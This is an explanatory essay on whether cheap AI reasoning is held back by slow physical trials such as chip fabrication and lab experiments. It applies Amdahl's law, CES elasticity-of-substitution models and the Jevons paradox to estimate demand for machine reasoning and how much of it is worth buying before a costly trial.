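# Cheap machine reasoning, slow physical trials and the demand for inference

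## The research loop and what makes one step the bottleneck

Research in science and engineering advances by testing ideas in the physical world. A chemist thinks of a compound, makes it and measures its effect. A chip company designs a processor, pays a factory to make it and then finds out whether it works. Each test also requires a lot of thinking, from reading the literature to writing software and analysing the results. AI models now do much of that thinking quickly and cheaply, but manufacturing, cell experiments and patient trials still take about as long as they used to. This raises the questions of whether the slow tests now limit progress and whether that leads people to buy more machine reasoning or less.

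A *trial* is one test against reality, such as a fabrication run, a training experiment at an AI company, a laboratory assay (a measurement of what a substance or device does) or a clinical trial. Trials come in loops in which someone proposes an idea, designs a trial to test it, runs the trial, analyses the result and uses it to choose the next trial. Reasoning can complete every step except running the trial.

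### One turn of the loop

DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, argues that some tasks need an input from outside the computer, because no model has access to a measurement that nobody has made. This answers the objection that if AI gets better at reasoning in general, it should also get better at choosing trials and checking conclusions, so nothing should stay scarce.

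What people loosely call "the experiment" is part physical trial and part reasoning. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes the physical event, the measurement an instrument produces, the processed data and the claim a scientist infers from them. The event and the measurement belong to the trial, while cleaning up the readings and deciding what they show are reasoning.

A laboratory test is the simplest example. In *AI accelerating scientific discovery*, Meyer recalls developing oximetry catheters, which measure oxygen in the blood, as an early-career engineer. Designing a test and writing the protocol took about a day, running the test in a bath of oxygenated fluid took an hour, and analysing and writing up the results took another day.

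Chips also need both long thinking and a long trial. Engineers design the circuit and then check it, mostly in simulation, before anything is made. Checking takes roughly half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 engineers. The company then sends the design to a factory, a step the industry calls a tape-out. An article on the engineering site EmbeddedRelated quotes industry figures of about 12 weeks to make a finished wafer, 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, and up to six more for packaging and testing. Making a wafer takes this long because the factory builds each chip in layers, at one to two days per layer, and an advanced design can have 80 or more. The engineers learn what they got wrong only after all this. Among respondents working on chips for fabrication, Siemens EDA found that 5% reported a first version good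 enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024, and the rest had to go through the process again.

At an AI company, the trial is often a test training run. A researcher thinks of a change to how a model learns, writes the code, trains a model with the change, compares it with one trained without the change, and decides whether the idea deserves a larger run. Every step except training and scoring the model is reasoning.

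Some steps are hard to class as either fast reasoning or slow physical work, because a task that consists entirely of reasoning can still be slow if it has to wait for someone to get to it. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) divides biomedical research into nine tasks and classes all of them as cognitive except the execution of experiments. The eight cognitive tasks include ethics approval and peer review. In one study the paper cites, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each review per round.

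### Money, wall-clock time and capacity

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) describes decisive tests in the physical world as "expensive, slow, and access-limited". Money, wall-clock time and capacity are therefore separate constraints. Wall-clock time is elapsed calendar time, as opposed to hours of labour or computing. Capacity is the number of trials that the available equipment can handle. An experiment may need only an hour on a particle accelerator, but the accelerator has a limited number of hours to share among experiments.

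Researchers can sometimes shorten a wait by spending more money or accepting less output. A company usually pays tens of millions of dollars for a tape-out and waits around half a year for the finished chip, according to the Reuters reporting in TechNode's *OpenAI's first AI chip to tape out at TSMC in first half* (2025), but it can pay a premium for faster manufacturing. Wafers spend most of their time in the factory waiting for machines, as EmbeddedRelated explains. The factory could easily shorten that wait by starting fewer wafers, but it would then make fewer chips.

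More equipment relieves a shortage of capacity but does much less to shorten the wait for each result. One of the automated chemistry systems that Hebenstreit and colleagues review handled 16 samples in parallel and completed 688 experiments in eight days, against an estimated half a day per experiment by hand. They count this as a speed-up of about forty times, which is correct for output. But the experiments made up 43 batches of 16, each taking about four and a half hours with the system running around the clock, so a chemist waiting for one particular result would hardly notice the difference from working by hand.

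This matters whenever each trial depends on the last. If each of ten chip revisions corrects faults that the previous one exposed, the ten fabrication runs must happen one after another, and nine more factories would not speed them up. A laboratory with enough money can save some time by running in advance every trial it might want next. If each trial has two possible outcomes, and the researchers already know what they would try after either, seven simultaneous trials cover three rounds. Ten rounds would need 1,023 trials. In practice, researchers seldom know what they would try next, because they get the idea from an unexpected result.

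### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic of speeding up one part of a process comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against the enthusiasm for machines with many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were housekeeping, which had to run in sequence. Even if engineers halved that share, Amdahl reasoned, it would hold the whole machine to five to seven times its sequential speed, however many processors they added. The paper contains no equations, but the argument is now usually written as one. If a share *p* of the total time goes to work that becomes *s* times faster, then

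speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

and as *s* grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*).

A 12-week loop might consist of 3 weeks of reasoning and 9 weeks of fabrication. If reasoning becomes ten times faster, it takes 0.3 weeks, so the whole loop takes 9.3 weeks and runs 1.29 times as fast. The table compares this with some other improvements.

| Change to the 12-week loop | New length (weeks) | Speed-up | Fabrication's share of the time |
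|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1 | 75% |
| Reasoning ten times faster | 9.3 | 1.29 | 97% |
| Reasoning instantaneous | 9 | 1.33 | 100% |
| Fabrication twice as fast | 7.5 | 1.6 | 60% |
| Reasoning ten times faster and fabrication twice as fast | 4.8 | 2.5 | 94% |

The bottleneck is the step whose improvement would speed up the whole loop most. In this loop that step was always fabrication, and faster reasoning only makes this more obvious. In Meyer's catheter work it was thinking, which took about sixteen hours for every hour in the bath. Reasoning ten times faster would cut the total from seventeen hours to 2.6, making the loop 6.5 times faster, and thinking would still take up most of that time. The bath would take longer than the thinking only if reasoning became more than sixteen times faster. The same AI model can therefore greatly speed up one laboratory and barely affect another,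 depending on how each divided its time beforehand.

Hebenstreit and colleagues work through a hypothetical three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of physical work. Three of the physical months are biological waiting, such as cell growth, that no technique can shorten. If cognitive work becomes 100 times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes 12.2 months. If the other nine months of physical work also become 25 times faster, it takes 3.6 months, and biological waiting rises from 8.3% of the project to 83%. The example is better read as an upper limit on the speedup than as a forecast, because the factors of 100 and 25 come from the more impressive results in the literature, and most of the eight senior researchers the team consulted thought them too high for designing and executing experiments.

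Ideas can limit the pace of research just as physical trials can, because one discovery may depend on another. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. If 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is insight that has to come one step at a time, research can speed up at most tenfold, which roughly matches Amodei's figure. The match is weak evidence for his prediction, because the 90/10 split is an assumption.

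Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work, which is its weakest point when applied to research. Better reasoning can change how many trials a project needs. A commenter in the forum thread *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* defends applying the law to AI research but concedes that choosing experiments very well could partly make up for their slowness. Chip design has plenty of room for such savings, because few chips work the first time. Suppose a chip needs three turns of the 12-week loop, or 36 weeks. If more careful design removes one turn, the project takes 24 weeks, a speed-up of 1.5, which is more than faster reasoning alone could achieve. Even if the extra care lengthened the reasoning in each turn from three weeks to five, two 14-week turns would take 28 weeks, still eight fewer than the original 36.

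### Reasoning compute and experiment compute

Developers first train an AI model by adjusting it on large amounts of data, then run it to produce output, a step called *inference*. *Reasoning compute* is the computing power a model uses when it reads papers, plans a test, writes code or analyses results. AI companies also need *experiment compute*, which serves as their researchers' laboratory. It powers the test training runs and evaluations they use to find out whether a new idea works.

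A training run can be classed with a furnace or a cell culture, even though it happens entirely inside computers, because researchers cannot get the result by thinking harder. They have to wait for the run to finish, and it occupies scarce chips until then. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a human, which gives 900 times as much thinking. Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that jobs were already waiting for computing power. Their guesses at the resulting acceleration ranged from 2 to 20 times. The interviews date from March 2024 and the interviewers found their subjects through their own professional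 networks, so the range is evidence of little more than how such researchers reason about the problem.

Most of the time in a small experiment goes into coding it, so cheap reasoning speeds it up a great deal. In a large experiment, the run itself takes most of the time. Researchers would gladly replace large runs with small ones, but some techniques work only at scale. One person Forethought interviewed suggested that training on human feedback, which improved GPT-3 and GPT-4, might have done nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2, in which case someone testing it on those smaller models would have dropped it.

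Mathematics provides an example of a research loop in which the test is both computational and quick. DeBardeleben describes a public table of the largest known networks of a certain kind, where a computer can check any proposed record exactly. No step in that loop has to wait for a furnace or a month of training. Contributors replaced 192 records between the start of 2026 and 7 October, though the update log is incomplete and does not prove that AI was the cause.

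In AI research, reasoning and experiments can compete for the same hardware. OpenAI uses AI chips for both training and inference, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint, so a company with a fixed stock of suitable chips must divide them between reasoning about experiments and running them. A biologist can buy more inference without giving up lab equipment such as an incubator.

### Why the bottleneck does not settle the demand for reasoning

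The 12-week loop shows that trials can limit progress without making more reasoning pointless or causing people to stop buying it.

Suppose a chip team always has another design to try, and each trial takes 12 weeks, three for reasoning and nine for fabrication. Reasoning then becomes ten times faster and ten times cheaper, while fabrication still takes nine weeks. If the team does the same amount of reasoning per trial as before, its loop shrinks to 9.3 weeks. It runs 1.29 times as many trials a year and buys 1.29 times as much reasoning at a tenth of the price, so its spending on reasoning falls by 87%. If it instead keeps the three weeks and does ten times as much reasoning in them, the loop still takes 12 weeks and its spending stays the same. It would spend more if it also ran many copies of a model side by side during those weeks.

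When trials are scarce, researchers have a reason to think harder about what to test in each one. Meyer, however, suggests that once design takes no effort, an engineer can test the weak ideas too, since each takes only an hour in the bath. That is true only if the bath would otherwise be idle. Meyer also says that equipment has become the constraint, in which case testing a weak idea takes an hour from a better one, and engineers again need to choose carefully which ideas to test.

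There is also a limit to how much thinking is useful per trial. DeBardeleben cites a study of an AI system that built up a web of scientific concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred, new concepts no longer took it further from its starting point, although it kept finding connections among the ideas it already had. At some point, a test is worth more than another round of thought. How soon depends on how far thinking can substitute for trials, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. That elasticity can't be inferred from the nine weeks that fabrication takes.

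## Economic models of output and of spending on reasoning

When reasoning became ten times cheaper, the chip team in the 12-week loop could either do the same amount of it per trial or do ten times as much. Economists describe this choice with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. It is the percentage by which a buyer seeking the cheapest mix of two inputs raises the ratio of one to the other when the first becomes 1% cheaper relative to the second. The team's σ is 0 if it does the same amount of reasoning per trial, and 1 if it does ten times as much, which leaves its spending on reasoning per trial unchanged. At σ = 0.4 the team would buy 2.5 times as much reasoning per trial for a quarter of the money, and at σ = 1.5 about 32 times as much for just over three times the money. Economists call two inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

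### How σ limits output

The *constant-elasticity-of-substitution* (CES) production function shows what a given σ means for output. If a laboratory uses an amount *R* of reasoning and *T* of trials in a year, its research output *Y* is

*Y* = [*a* × *R*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *a*) × *T*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of reasoning. Slow fabrication enters the formula as a small *T*, because the laboratory can fit fewer trials into a year.

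Suppose that σ is below 1 and that AI makes *R* enormous while *T* stays the same. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the reasoning term shrinks towards zero and output approaches (1 − *a*)^(σ/(σ−1)) × *T*. More thinking can't take the laboratory past that limit, but twice as many trials would double it. Nobody can observe *a* directly, so economists use *s*, reasoning's share of total cost before the change. Provided the laboratory pays for each input what an extra unit is worth, unlimited reasoning multiplies its output by

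(1 − *s*)^(σ/(σ−1))

A laboratory with *s* = 0.1 and σ = 0.4 can raise its output by at most 7.3% through additional reasoning, and ten times as much reasoning would raise it by 7.0%. If σ were 1.5, the same tenfold increase would raise output by 39%, and further increases would raise it without limit. The table gives the largest possible multiple of output for other values of σ below 1.

| Reasoning's initial share of cost | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.9 |
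|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 2.6 |
| 25% | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 2.4 | 13 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.59 | 2 | 8 | 512 |

The σ = 0.5 column applies Amdahl's law to shares of cost instead of shares of time. Reasoning took up 25% of the 12-week loop, and making it instantaneous made the loop 1.33 times as fast. A σ above 0.5 allows for savings that Amdahl's law leaves out, such as careful design that makes a fabrication run unnecessary. The limit rises steeply as σ approaches 1, so a modest error in estimating σ can matter more than a large error in the cost share.

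Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research similarly. In his model, the effect of AI in a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs (roughly *s*), how productive it is at them (roughly *R*) and how strong the bottlenecks are (roughly σ).

### Weak links in the wider economy

Economists have mostly applied this reasoning to whole economies, using the term "weak links". In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones start from Baumol's cost disease, the observation that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of the economy while slower ones expand. Growth may therefore depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

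In one model, machines make some goods and people make the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between goods, σ, is below 1. When machines take over another good, their share of the economy rises. But the goods they already make keep getting cheaper, and people don't buy enough more of them to offset the lower prices, so the share of spending on those goods falls. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining goods each year. Growth stays steady and the machines' share of income settles at around a third, even though people end up making almost none of the goods.

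Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, note that if one input is in fixed supply and complements all the others, it eventually limits output and its share of income rises towards 100%. They apply this to natural resources, whose share is below 5% and not appreciably rising, and conclude that a hard resource limit is unlikely in the foreseeable future. A similar check would work for research. If σ is below 1 and trials are becoming the bottleneck, trials should take up a growing share of research budgets, unless laboratories allocate scarce equipment by queue instead of by price.

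*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits a weak-link model to American data. In the model, production requires many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them. Either people or machines can do a given task, and firms switch to machines once machines are cheaper. The data cover private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries, including computers and software, from 1987 to 2017.

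Official statistics don't record which tasks firms have automated, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one by a given year. They also assume that firms first automate the tasks with above-average labour costs. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth. These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If firms actually automated tasks half as fast, the lower bound of 3.6 points drops to 0.1.

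The model's best-known example is an unlimited supply of software. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so at σ = 0.5 this supply would make Americans "just 2% richer", as Jones (2026) put it in the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. At σ = 0.3 the gain would be under 1%.

The same formula gives answers that vary much more with σ when it is applied to cognitive work as a whole. If cognitive work makes up a third of the economy, an unlimited amount of it would raise output by a little under 20% at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti used σ = 0.5 in January 2026, which gives a gain of 50%. By July their paper used 0.2, according to the blogger Bayesian Investor, which gives 11%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a gain of 19% from Jones's published essay, but in that calculation cognitive labour accounts for half of all inputs.

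These calculations leave out any new inventions that cheap reasoning might lead to. Jones and Tonetti therefore also simulate an economy that spends part of its output on research. The research improves machines, and better machines lead to more automation and more output. If machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole, annual growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and people are 13% richer in 2060 than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

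The simulations show that strong feedback is compatible with a long delay, but the dates they produce are unreliable. In a February talk that Balsinde (2026) summarised in *Past Automation and Future AI*, the two economists put the delay before explosive growth at 75 years. A month later, the computer-industry version put it at under 35 years.

Jones and Tonetti also support their choice of σ with the history of computers. The share of value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) that went to computers rose from around 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, while the number of transistors on a chip has grown by a factor of about 50 million since the 1970s. The price of computing fell so fast that its share of income shrank even though its quantity grew vastly, as one would expect with complements. Dollar payments to computers still rose, because US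 output in current dollars has more than doubled since 2000, which outweighs the 30% fall in the share. The figures come from statistics published in 2024, so they miss most of the recent surge in AI spending.

The σ in this model measures substitution between tasks across the whole economy, so it is little guide to σ between reasoning and trials in a laboratory. Some of the weak links that slow the economy are reasoning tasks. Jones points out that computers can invert matrices at great speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI could take over those decisions, but an experiment that needs a wafer would still have to wait for it to be fabricated.

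### Objections to the weak-link model

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern. In practice, companies have strong incentives to aim research at whichever task is slowing them down. If fabrication limits chip design, faster prototyping and more accurate simulators both become more valuable. In the CES function, faster prototyping raises *T*, which raises the limit on output in proportion. A more accurate simulator lets reasoning replace some trials, which raises σ.

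The model partly allows for new methods. Jones and Tonetti treat tilling the soil as one task, whether farmers do it by hand, with an ox and plough, or with a GPS-guided tractor. A laboratory that replaced a slow assay with a quick one would likewise be doing the same task by a new method. This doesn't address Coey's point that the effort would go disproportionately to the slowest task. Incentives don't guarantee success, though. Chip makers have long had reason to shorten fabrication, yet advanced wafers take longer to make than simpler ones.

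Coey also notes that the model doesn't include separate feedback from AI improving AI, or a growing population of digital workers to relieve a shortage of human ones. AI might also change quantities the model holds constant, such as how easily researchers build on earlier discoveries. Coey suggests these additions for future models but doesn't calculate how much they would speed up growth.

The blogger Bayesian Investor thinks tasks are automated too slowly in the model. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because robots should match a typical person at general labour by around 2030. Data ending between 2017 and 2023 would show little of what general-purpose AI can do. In a talk, Jones gives self-driving cars as a reason to expect a slower pace, because more than 20 years have passed since the 2005 driverless race held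 by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

This disagreement is mostly about how soon machines can replace human labour, so it matters less for research trials than for economic growth. A robot that pipettes all night doesn't make cells grow faster. Bayesian Investor also expects some weak links, such as energy, to remain after human labour stops being one. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century full automation* considers AI systems that can propose experiments but can't run them, or can run them but can't get regulatory clearance. Even if people had to do only 1% of the work, that could plausibly delay the rest.

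Two other models suggest that the early effects of automation are a poor guide to later ones. In *Workflows and Automation*, people get better at one task by doing related ones. Automating the first few of these related tasks adds little, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more. Gans and Goldfarb, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), find that partial automation can make the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable, because workers can concentrate on them. If laboratories work this way, cheap reasoning should raise the pay of people who are good at running trials.

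Jones writes that the weak-link account "will likely prove to be incorrect on many dimensions", in a passage that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI links, 8/21/2026*.

### How much reasoning people buy

Laboratories want reasoning because it helps them produce research, so their demand for it is a *derived demand*. When the price of reasoning falls, they buy more for two reasons. They use more of it in each trial, and how much more depends on σ. Research also becomes cheaper, so its funders want more of it. This second effect depends on η, the percentage by which purchases of finished research rise when it becomes 1% cheaper. A company that needs one working chip has an η near zero, while a drug company with many promising compounds and too little money to develop them may have a high η.

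The *price elasticity of demand* for reasoning is the percentage by which purchases rise when its price falls by 1%. If laboratories can get as many trials as they want at a constant price, it equals

(1 − *s*)σ + *s*η

When reasoning becomes 1% cheaper, the cost of research falls by *s*%, so people buy *s*η% more research. Reasoning also becomes (1 − *s*)% cheaper relative to research as a whole, so each unit of research uses (1 − *s*)σ% more of it. The elasticity of demand for reasoning is the sum of these two effects. With *s* = 0.1, η = 2 and σ = 0.4, it is 0.2 + 0.36 = 0.56, so total spending on reasoning falls because purchases rise by a smaller percentage than the price drops. With σ = 1.5, the elasticity is 1.55 and spending rises.

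Now suppose the number of trials is fixed, perhaps because every factory is full. Extra reasoning must go into the same trials, where it adds less and less. The elasticity becomes

ση / ((1 − *s*)η + *s*σ)

which is 0.43 for σ = 0.4 and 1.54 for σ = 1.5. Both formulas are averages of σ and η, with weights 1 − *s* and *s*. The first is an ordinary average and the second a harmonic one, which is never higher. A fixed supply of trials therefore never makes purchases of reasoning more responsive to its price.

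The next table shows what happens in these examples if reasoning becomes ten times cheaper. Every figure is a multiple of the starting value. The values of σ and η are illustrative.

| σ and supply of trials | Reasoning bought | Spending on reasoning | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, available at a constant price | 3.1 | 0.31 | 1.30 |
| 0.4, fixed | 2.6 | 0.26 | 1.05 |
| 1.5, available at a constant price | 38 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
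| 1.5, fixed | 37 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

With σ = 0.4, fixing the supply of trials removes most of the laboratory's gain in output but only slightly changes its spending on reasoning. Reasoning is a small part of total cost, so spending on it depends mainly on σ and little on η.

Total spending on reasoning rises as its price falls if the elasticity is above 1. If trials are available at a constant price, the exact condition is

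(1 − *s*)σ + *s*η > 1

and if their number is fixed, it is

(1 − *s*)/σ + *s*/η < 1

For *s* = 0.1 and σ = 0.4, the first condition requires an η above 6.4, meaning that research purchases would have to rise by more than 6.4% for every 1% fall in cost. No value of η satisfies the second condition, because when trials are fixed and σ is below 1, spending can rise only if reasoning makes up more than 1 − σ of total cost, which is 60% here.

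The share *s* changes as the price keeps falling, so these conditions apply only to small price changes. If σ is below 1, reasoning becomes a smaller share of cost, the elasticity moves towards σ, and spending on reasoning must eventually fall. If σ is above 1, reasoning becomes a larger share of cost and the elasticity moves towards η. A laboratory that can easily replace trials with reasoning may therefore spend more on reasoning at first and less later, if demand for research grows little as research gets cheaper.

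### Dearer trials and cheaper machines

The effect of a trial bottleneck on demand for reasoning is a different matter from the effect of reasoning's own price. If trials become 1% more expensive, laboratories use σ% more reasoning per trial. But research also costs more, so they do less of it. The change in total purchases of reasoning is

(1 − *s*)(σ − η)%

With *s* = 0.1, σ = 0.4 and η = 2, purchases of reasoning fall by 1.44%, even though the laboratory uses more reasoning on each remaining trial. Purchases rise only if σ is greater than η. That might be true of a company that must get a particular chip working at any cost, but it is less likely for one that can drop a project and spend the money elsewhere.

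Up to this point, reasoning has included thinking by people as well as by machines. AI can also win business from human thinkers, so demand for machine reasoning may respond strongly to price even if demand for reasoning as a whole doesn't. The first demand formula works here too, one level down. Let *m* be the machines' share of spending on reasoning, θ the elasticity of substitution between machine and human reasoning, and *E* the price elasticity of demand for all reasoning. At constant wages, the price elasticity of demand for machine reasoning is

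(1 − *m*)θ + *mE*

If *E* is 0.56 and θ is 3, the result is 2.8 when machines account for 10% of the reasoning bill and 0.80 when they account for 90%. A laboratory could spend more on AI every year while it replaces human work, then less once little human work is left to replace. Fast growth in AI spending today is therefore compatible with a low σ between reasoning and trials.

### Tokens, spending and hardware

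Demand for machine reasoning can be measured in tokens, spending or chips. A *token* is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one, and AI companies usually charge by the token. Suppose engineers get ten times as many tokens out of each chip, and AI companies pass on the whole saving to customers. The laboratory with σ = 0.4 and available trials will use 3.1 times as many tokens, but its spending and the number of chips it needs will both fall by 69%. If the price instead drops tenfold because AI companies accept lower profits, the laboratory's spending will still fall by 69%, but it will need 3.1 times as many chips because each chip produces no more tokens than before.

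A rise in token use is weak evidence of rising spending, because token use rises when the price falls at any elasticity above zero. The price of machine intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, whose abstract Taylor (2026) reprints in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives freely available online*. After a fall of that size, the σ = 0.4 laboratory would buy 21 times as much reasoning and spend 2% as much on it as before. Actual spending on AI has risen sharply, but this is weak evidence of a high elasticity. Models can now do work that they couldn't previously do at any price, which gives people a reason to spend more even if they respond weakly to price.

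The *Jevons paradox* occurs when using a resource more efficiently increases total use of it. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient engines had increased Britain's total use of coal, because steam power became cheap enough for new purposes. For AI, the underlying resource is hardware or electricity. If a chip becomes 1% more productive and the price per token falls by 1%, token purchases must rise by more than 1% before anyone needs more chips. The paradox therefore requires a price elasticity above 1, the same condition as for rising spending. If AI companies keep part of the saving as profit, the elasticity must be even higher.

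### Does demand for reasoning have a saturation point?

Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues argue in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) that the condition will be met. Growth in earlier uses of computing, such as video streaming, slowed once people had as much as they wanted. Between 2010 and 2018, data centres did 550% more computing while using only about 6% more electricity. Wiesner and colleagues argue that reasoning models are different because a model can keep improving its answer by exploring more possibilities or checking its work again. The researchers expect that even hardware ten times as efficient and software a thousand times as efficient would probably lead to deeper reasoning and larger deployments, with no energy savings.

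They acknowledge that such a rebound requires elastic demand, but demand can be inelastic even without a saturation point. In the CES function, extra reasoning always raises output, yet at σ = 0.4 spending on reasoning falls as it gets cheaper because each addition is worth so little.

They also say that performance keeps rising with exponential increases in computing, which suggests a more modest result. Suppose each tenfold increase in reasoning brings the same improvement, and each improvement is worth the same amount of money. The value of one extra unit of reasoning is then inversely proportional to the amount already in use. If the price falls to a tenth, a buyer will use ten times as much and spend the same as before. If the price fell because chips became more efficient, the number of chips in use also stays the same. For hardware use to grow, later improvements must be worth more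 than earlier ones, or new buyers must arrive. Mathematics may meet the first condition, since a nearly complete proof is worth much less than a complete one.

Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, treats the rebound as a hypothesis with conditions. Hill's subject is machine evaluation, in which an AI model scores, ranks or checks something. The title refers to a commercial model named after Jevons. If evaluation became cheap enough, a firm might check all its transactions instead of 10%, or assess each proposal against twenty criteria instead of three. Hill expects total use to rise if the fall in cost is large, firms have many evaluations they would like to run but can't afford, and other costs don't dominate. It may not rise much if extra evaluations are of little value, the law limits automation or people don't trust the results.

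Demand for evaluations depends on the full cost of a usable one, which includes assembling the evidence, setting the criteria and dealing with exceptions, as well as inference. If inference makes up 20% of that cost and becomes ten times cheaper, the whole evaluation becomes only 18% cheaper. Even if firms bought 2% more evaluations for each 1% fall in cost, they would run about 49% more of them and spend 85% less on inference, assuming each evaluation used as much inference as before. In research, the other costs usually include the trial, which is often the largest of them.

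More evaluation can also add very little information. Hill cites a study which found that nine leading AI models acting as judges were together worth only about two independent votes on the tasks tested, because their judgements were closely correlated. A chip team that pays to consult a ninth model before fabrication may therefore get a judgement that repeats the errors of the first eight.

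## How much reasoning is worth buying before a slow trial

More checking before a fabrication run can stop a company from making a chip that doesn't work, but each extra check costs money and is less likely than the last to find a fault. How much checking is worthwhile depends mainly on what the company would lose if the chip failed.

### The cost of a success

Suppose a team spends an amount *r* on reasoning, then runs a trial, and repeats both steps until a trial succeeds. Each trial costs *C*, which includes its price and whatever the team loses by waiting for the result. If the chance of success is *p*(*r*), the team needs 1/*p*(*r*) trials on average, so the expected cost of a success is

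(*C* + *r*) / *p*(*r*)

More reasoning makes each attempt more expensive but reduces the number of attempts. To find the best balance, suppose that *p* is proportional to *r*^α, so that spending 1% more on reasoning raises the chance of success by α%. The extra spending also raises the cost of an attempt by *r*/(*C* + *r*)%. It pays for itself until *r*/(*C* + *r*) reaches α, which happens at

*r* = α*C* / (1 − α)

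For example, a fabrication run might cost $1 million and take 12 weeks, during which the company loses $250,000 a week in delayed sales. *C* is then $4 million, and with α = 0.1 the company should spend about $444,000 on reasoning before each run. If it ignored the delay, it would spend only $111,000.

The value of 0.1 is illustrative, though results from software tasks give it some support. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that AI agents performed about 25% better on software engineering tasks when they could use 10 million tokens instead of 1 million. If that means they solved 25% more tasks, α is 0.097. If it means 25 percentage points, α depends on the starting success rate, and a rise from 40% to 65% would make it 0.21. A software agent can run its code and see what fails, so extra tokens may help less before a trial that gives no feedback until the end.

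The formula for *r* contains the cost of the trial but not the price of tokens. If tokens become 100 times cheaper, the company should still spend $444,000 before each run, but that now buys 100 times as many tokens. Its chance of success rises by a factor of 100^0.1, or 1.58. It therefore needs 37% fewer runs for each working chip and spends 37% less on reasoning. Its total spending on reasoning also falls by 37% unless it starts more projects. To keep the total unchanged, it would have to produce 58% more working chips.

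The next table repeats the calculation for other values of α, with *C* still at $4 million.

| α | Best spending on reasoning per run | Multiple of the chance of success when tokens become 100 times cheaper | Change in reasoning cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $211,000 | 1.26 | −21% |
| 0.1 | $444,000 | 1.58 | −37% |
| 0.2 | $1,000,000 | 2.5 | −60% |
| 0.3 | $1,714,000 | 4.0 | −75% |

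Spending per run stays constant because the assumed shape of *p* sets the elasticity of substitution between reasoning and trials to exactly 1, so the result is not evidence of the real elasticity. The more useful result is that a trial ten times as costly justifies ten times as much reasoning.

The company loses little if it spends slightly too much or too little on reasoning. With α = 0.1, spending half or twice the best amount raises the cost of a success by less than 3%, and spending a tenth of the best amount raises it by about 15%. Similar companies could therefore have very different reasoning budgets and little reason to change them.

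Reasoning also delays the project. At $250,000 a week, the $444,000 budget would cover less than two weeks of delay while engineers think, with nothing left to pay them. If an AI model did the same thinking in a day, the delay would cost about $36,000 and most of the budget could go on tokens. Faster machine reasoning can therefore increase spending on tokens even if the total budget for reasoning stays the same.

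### Likely successes and unrepeatable trials

A probability can't exceed 1, so the power law must fail once success becomes likely. A company whose chips already work 70% of the time can't multiply its chance of success by 1.58. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes how success rates on a set of test problems rise as AI models get more computing power. Between about 20% and 80%, each time computing power is multiplied by the same factor, the success rate rises by roughly the same number of percentage points. Above that range, the gains shrink. AISI found a similar pattern in hacking tests, where each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate.

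Cheaper tokens can therefore reduce the best budget for reasoning. Suppose each tenfold increase in reasoning adds ten percentage points to the chance of a working chip. For a company that starts at 43%, α is 0.1 and the best budget is again $444,000 per run. When tokens become 100 times cheaper, its chance of success rises to about 62%. Another 1% of reasoning now raises that chance by a smaller proportion, so the company should cut its spending on reasoning to about $300,000 per run.

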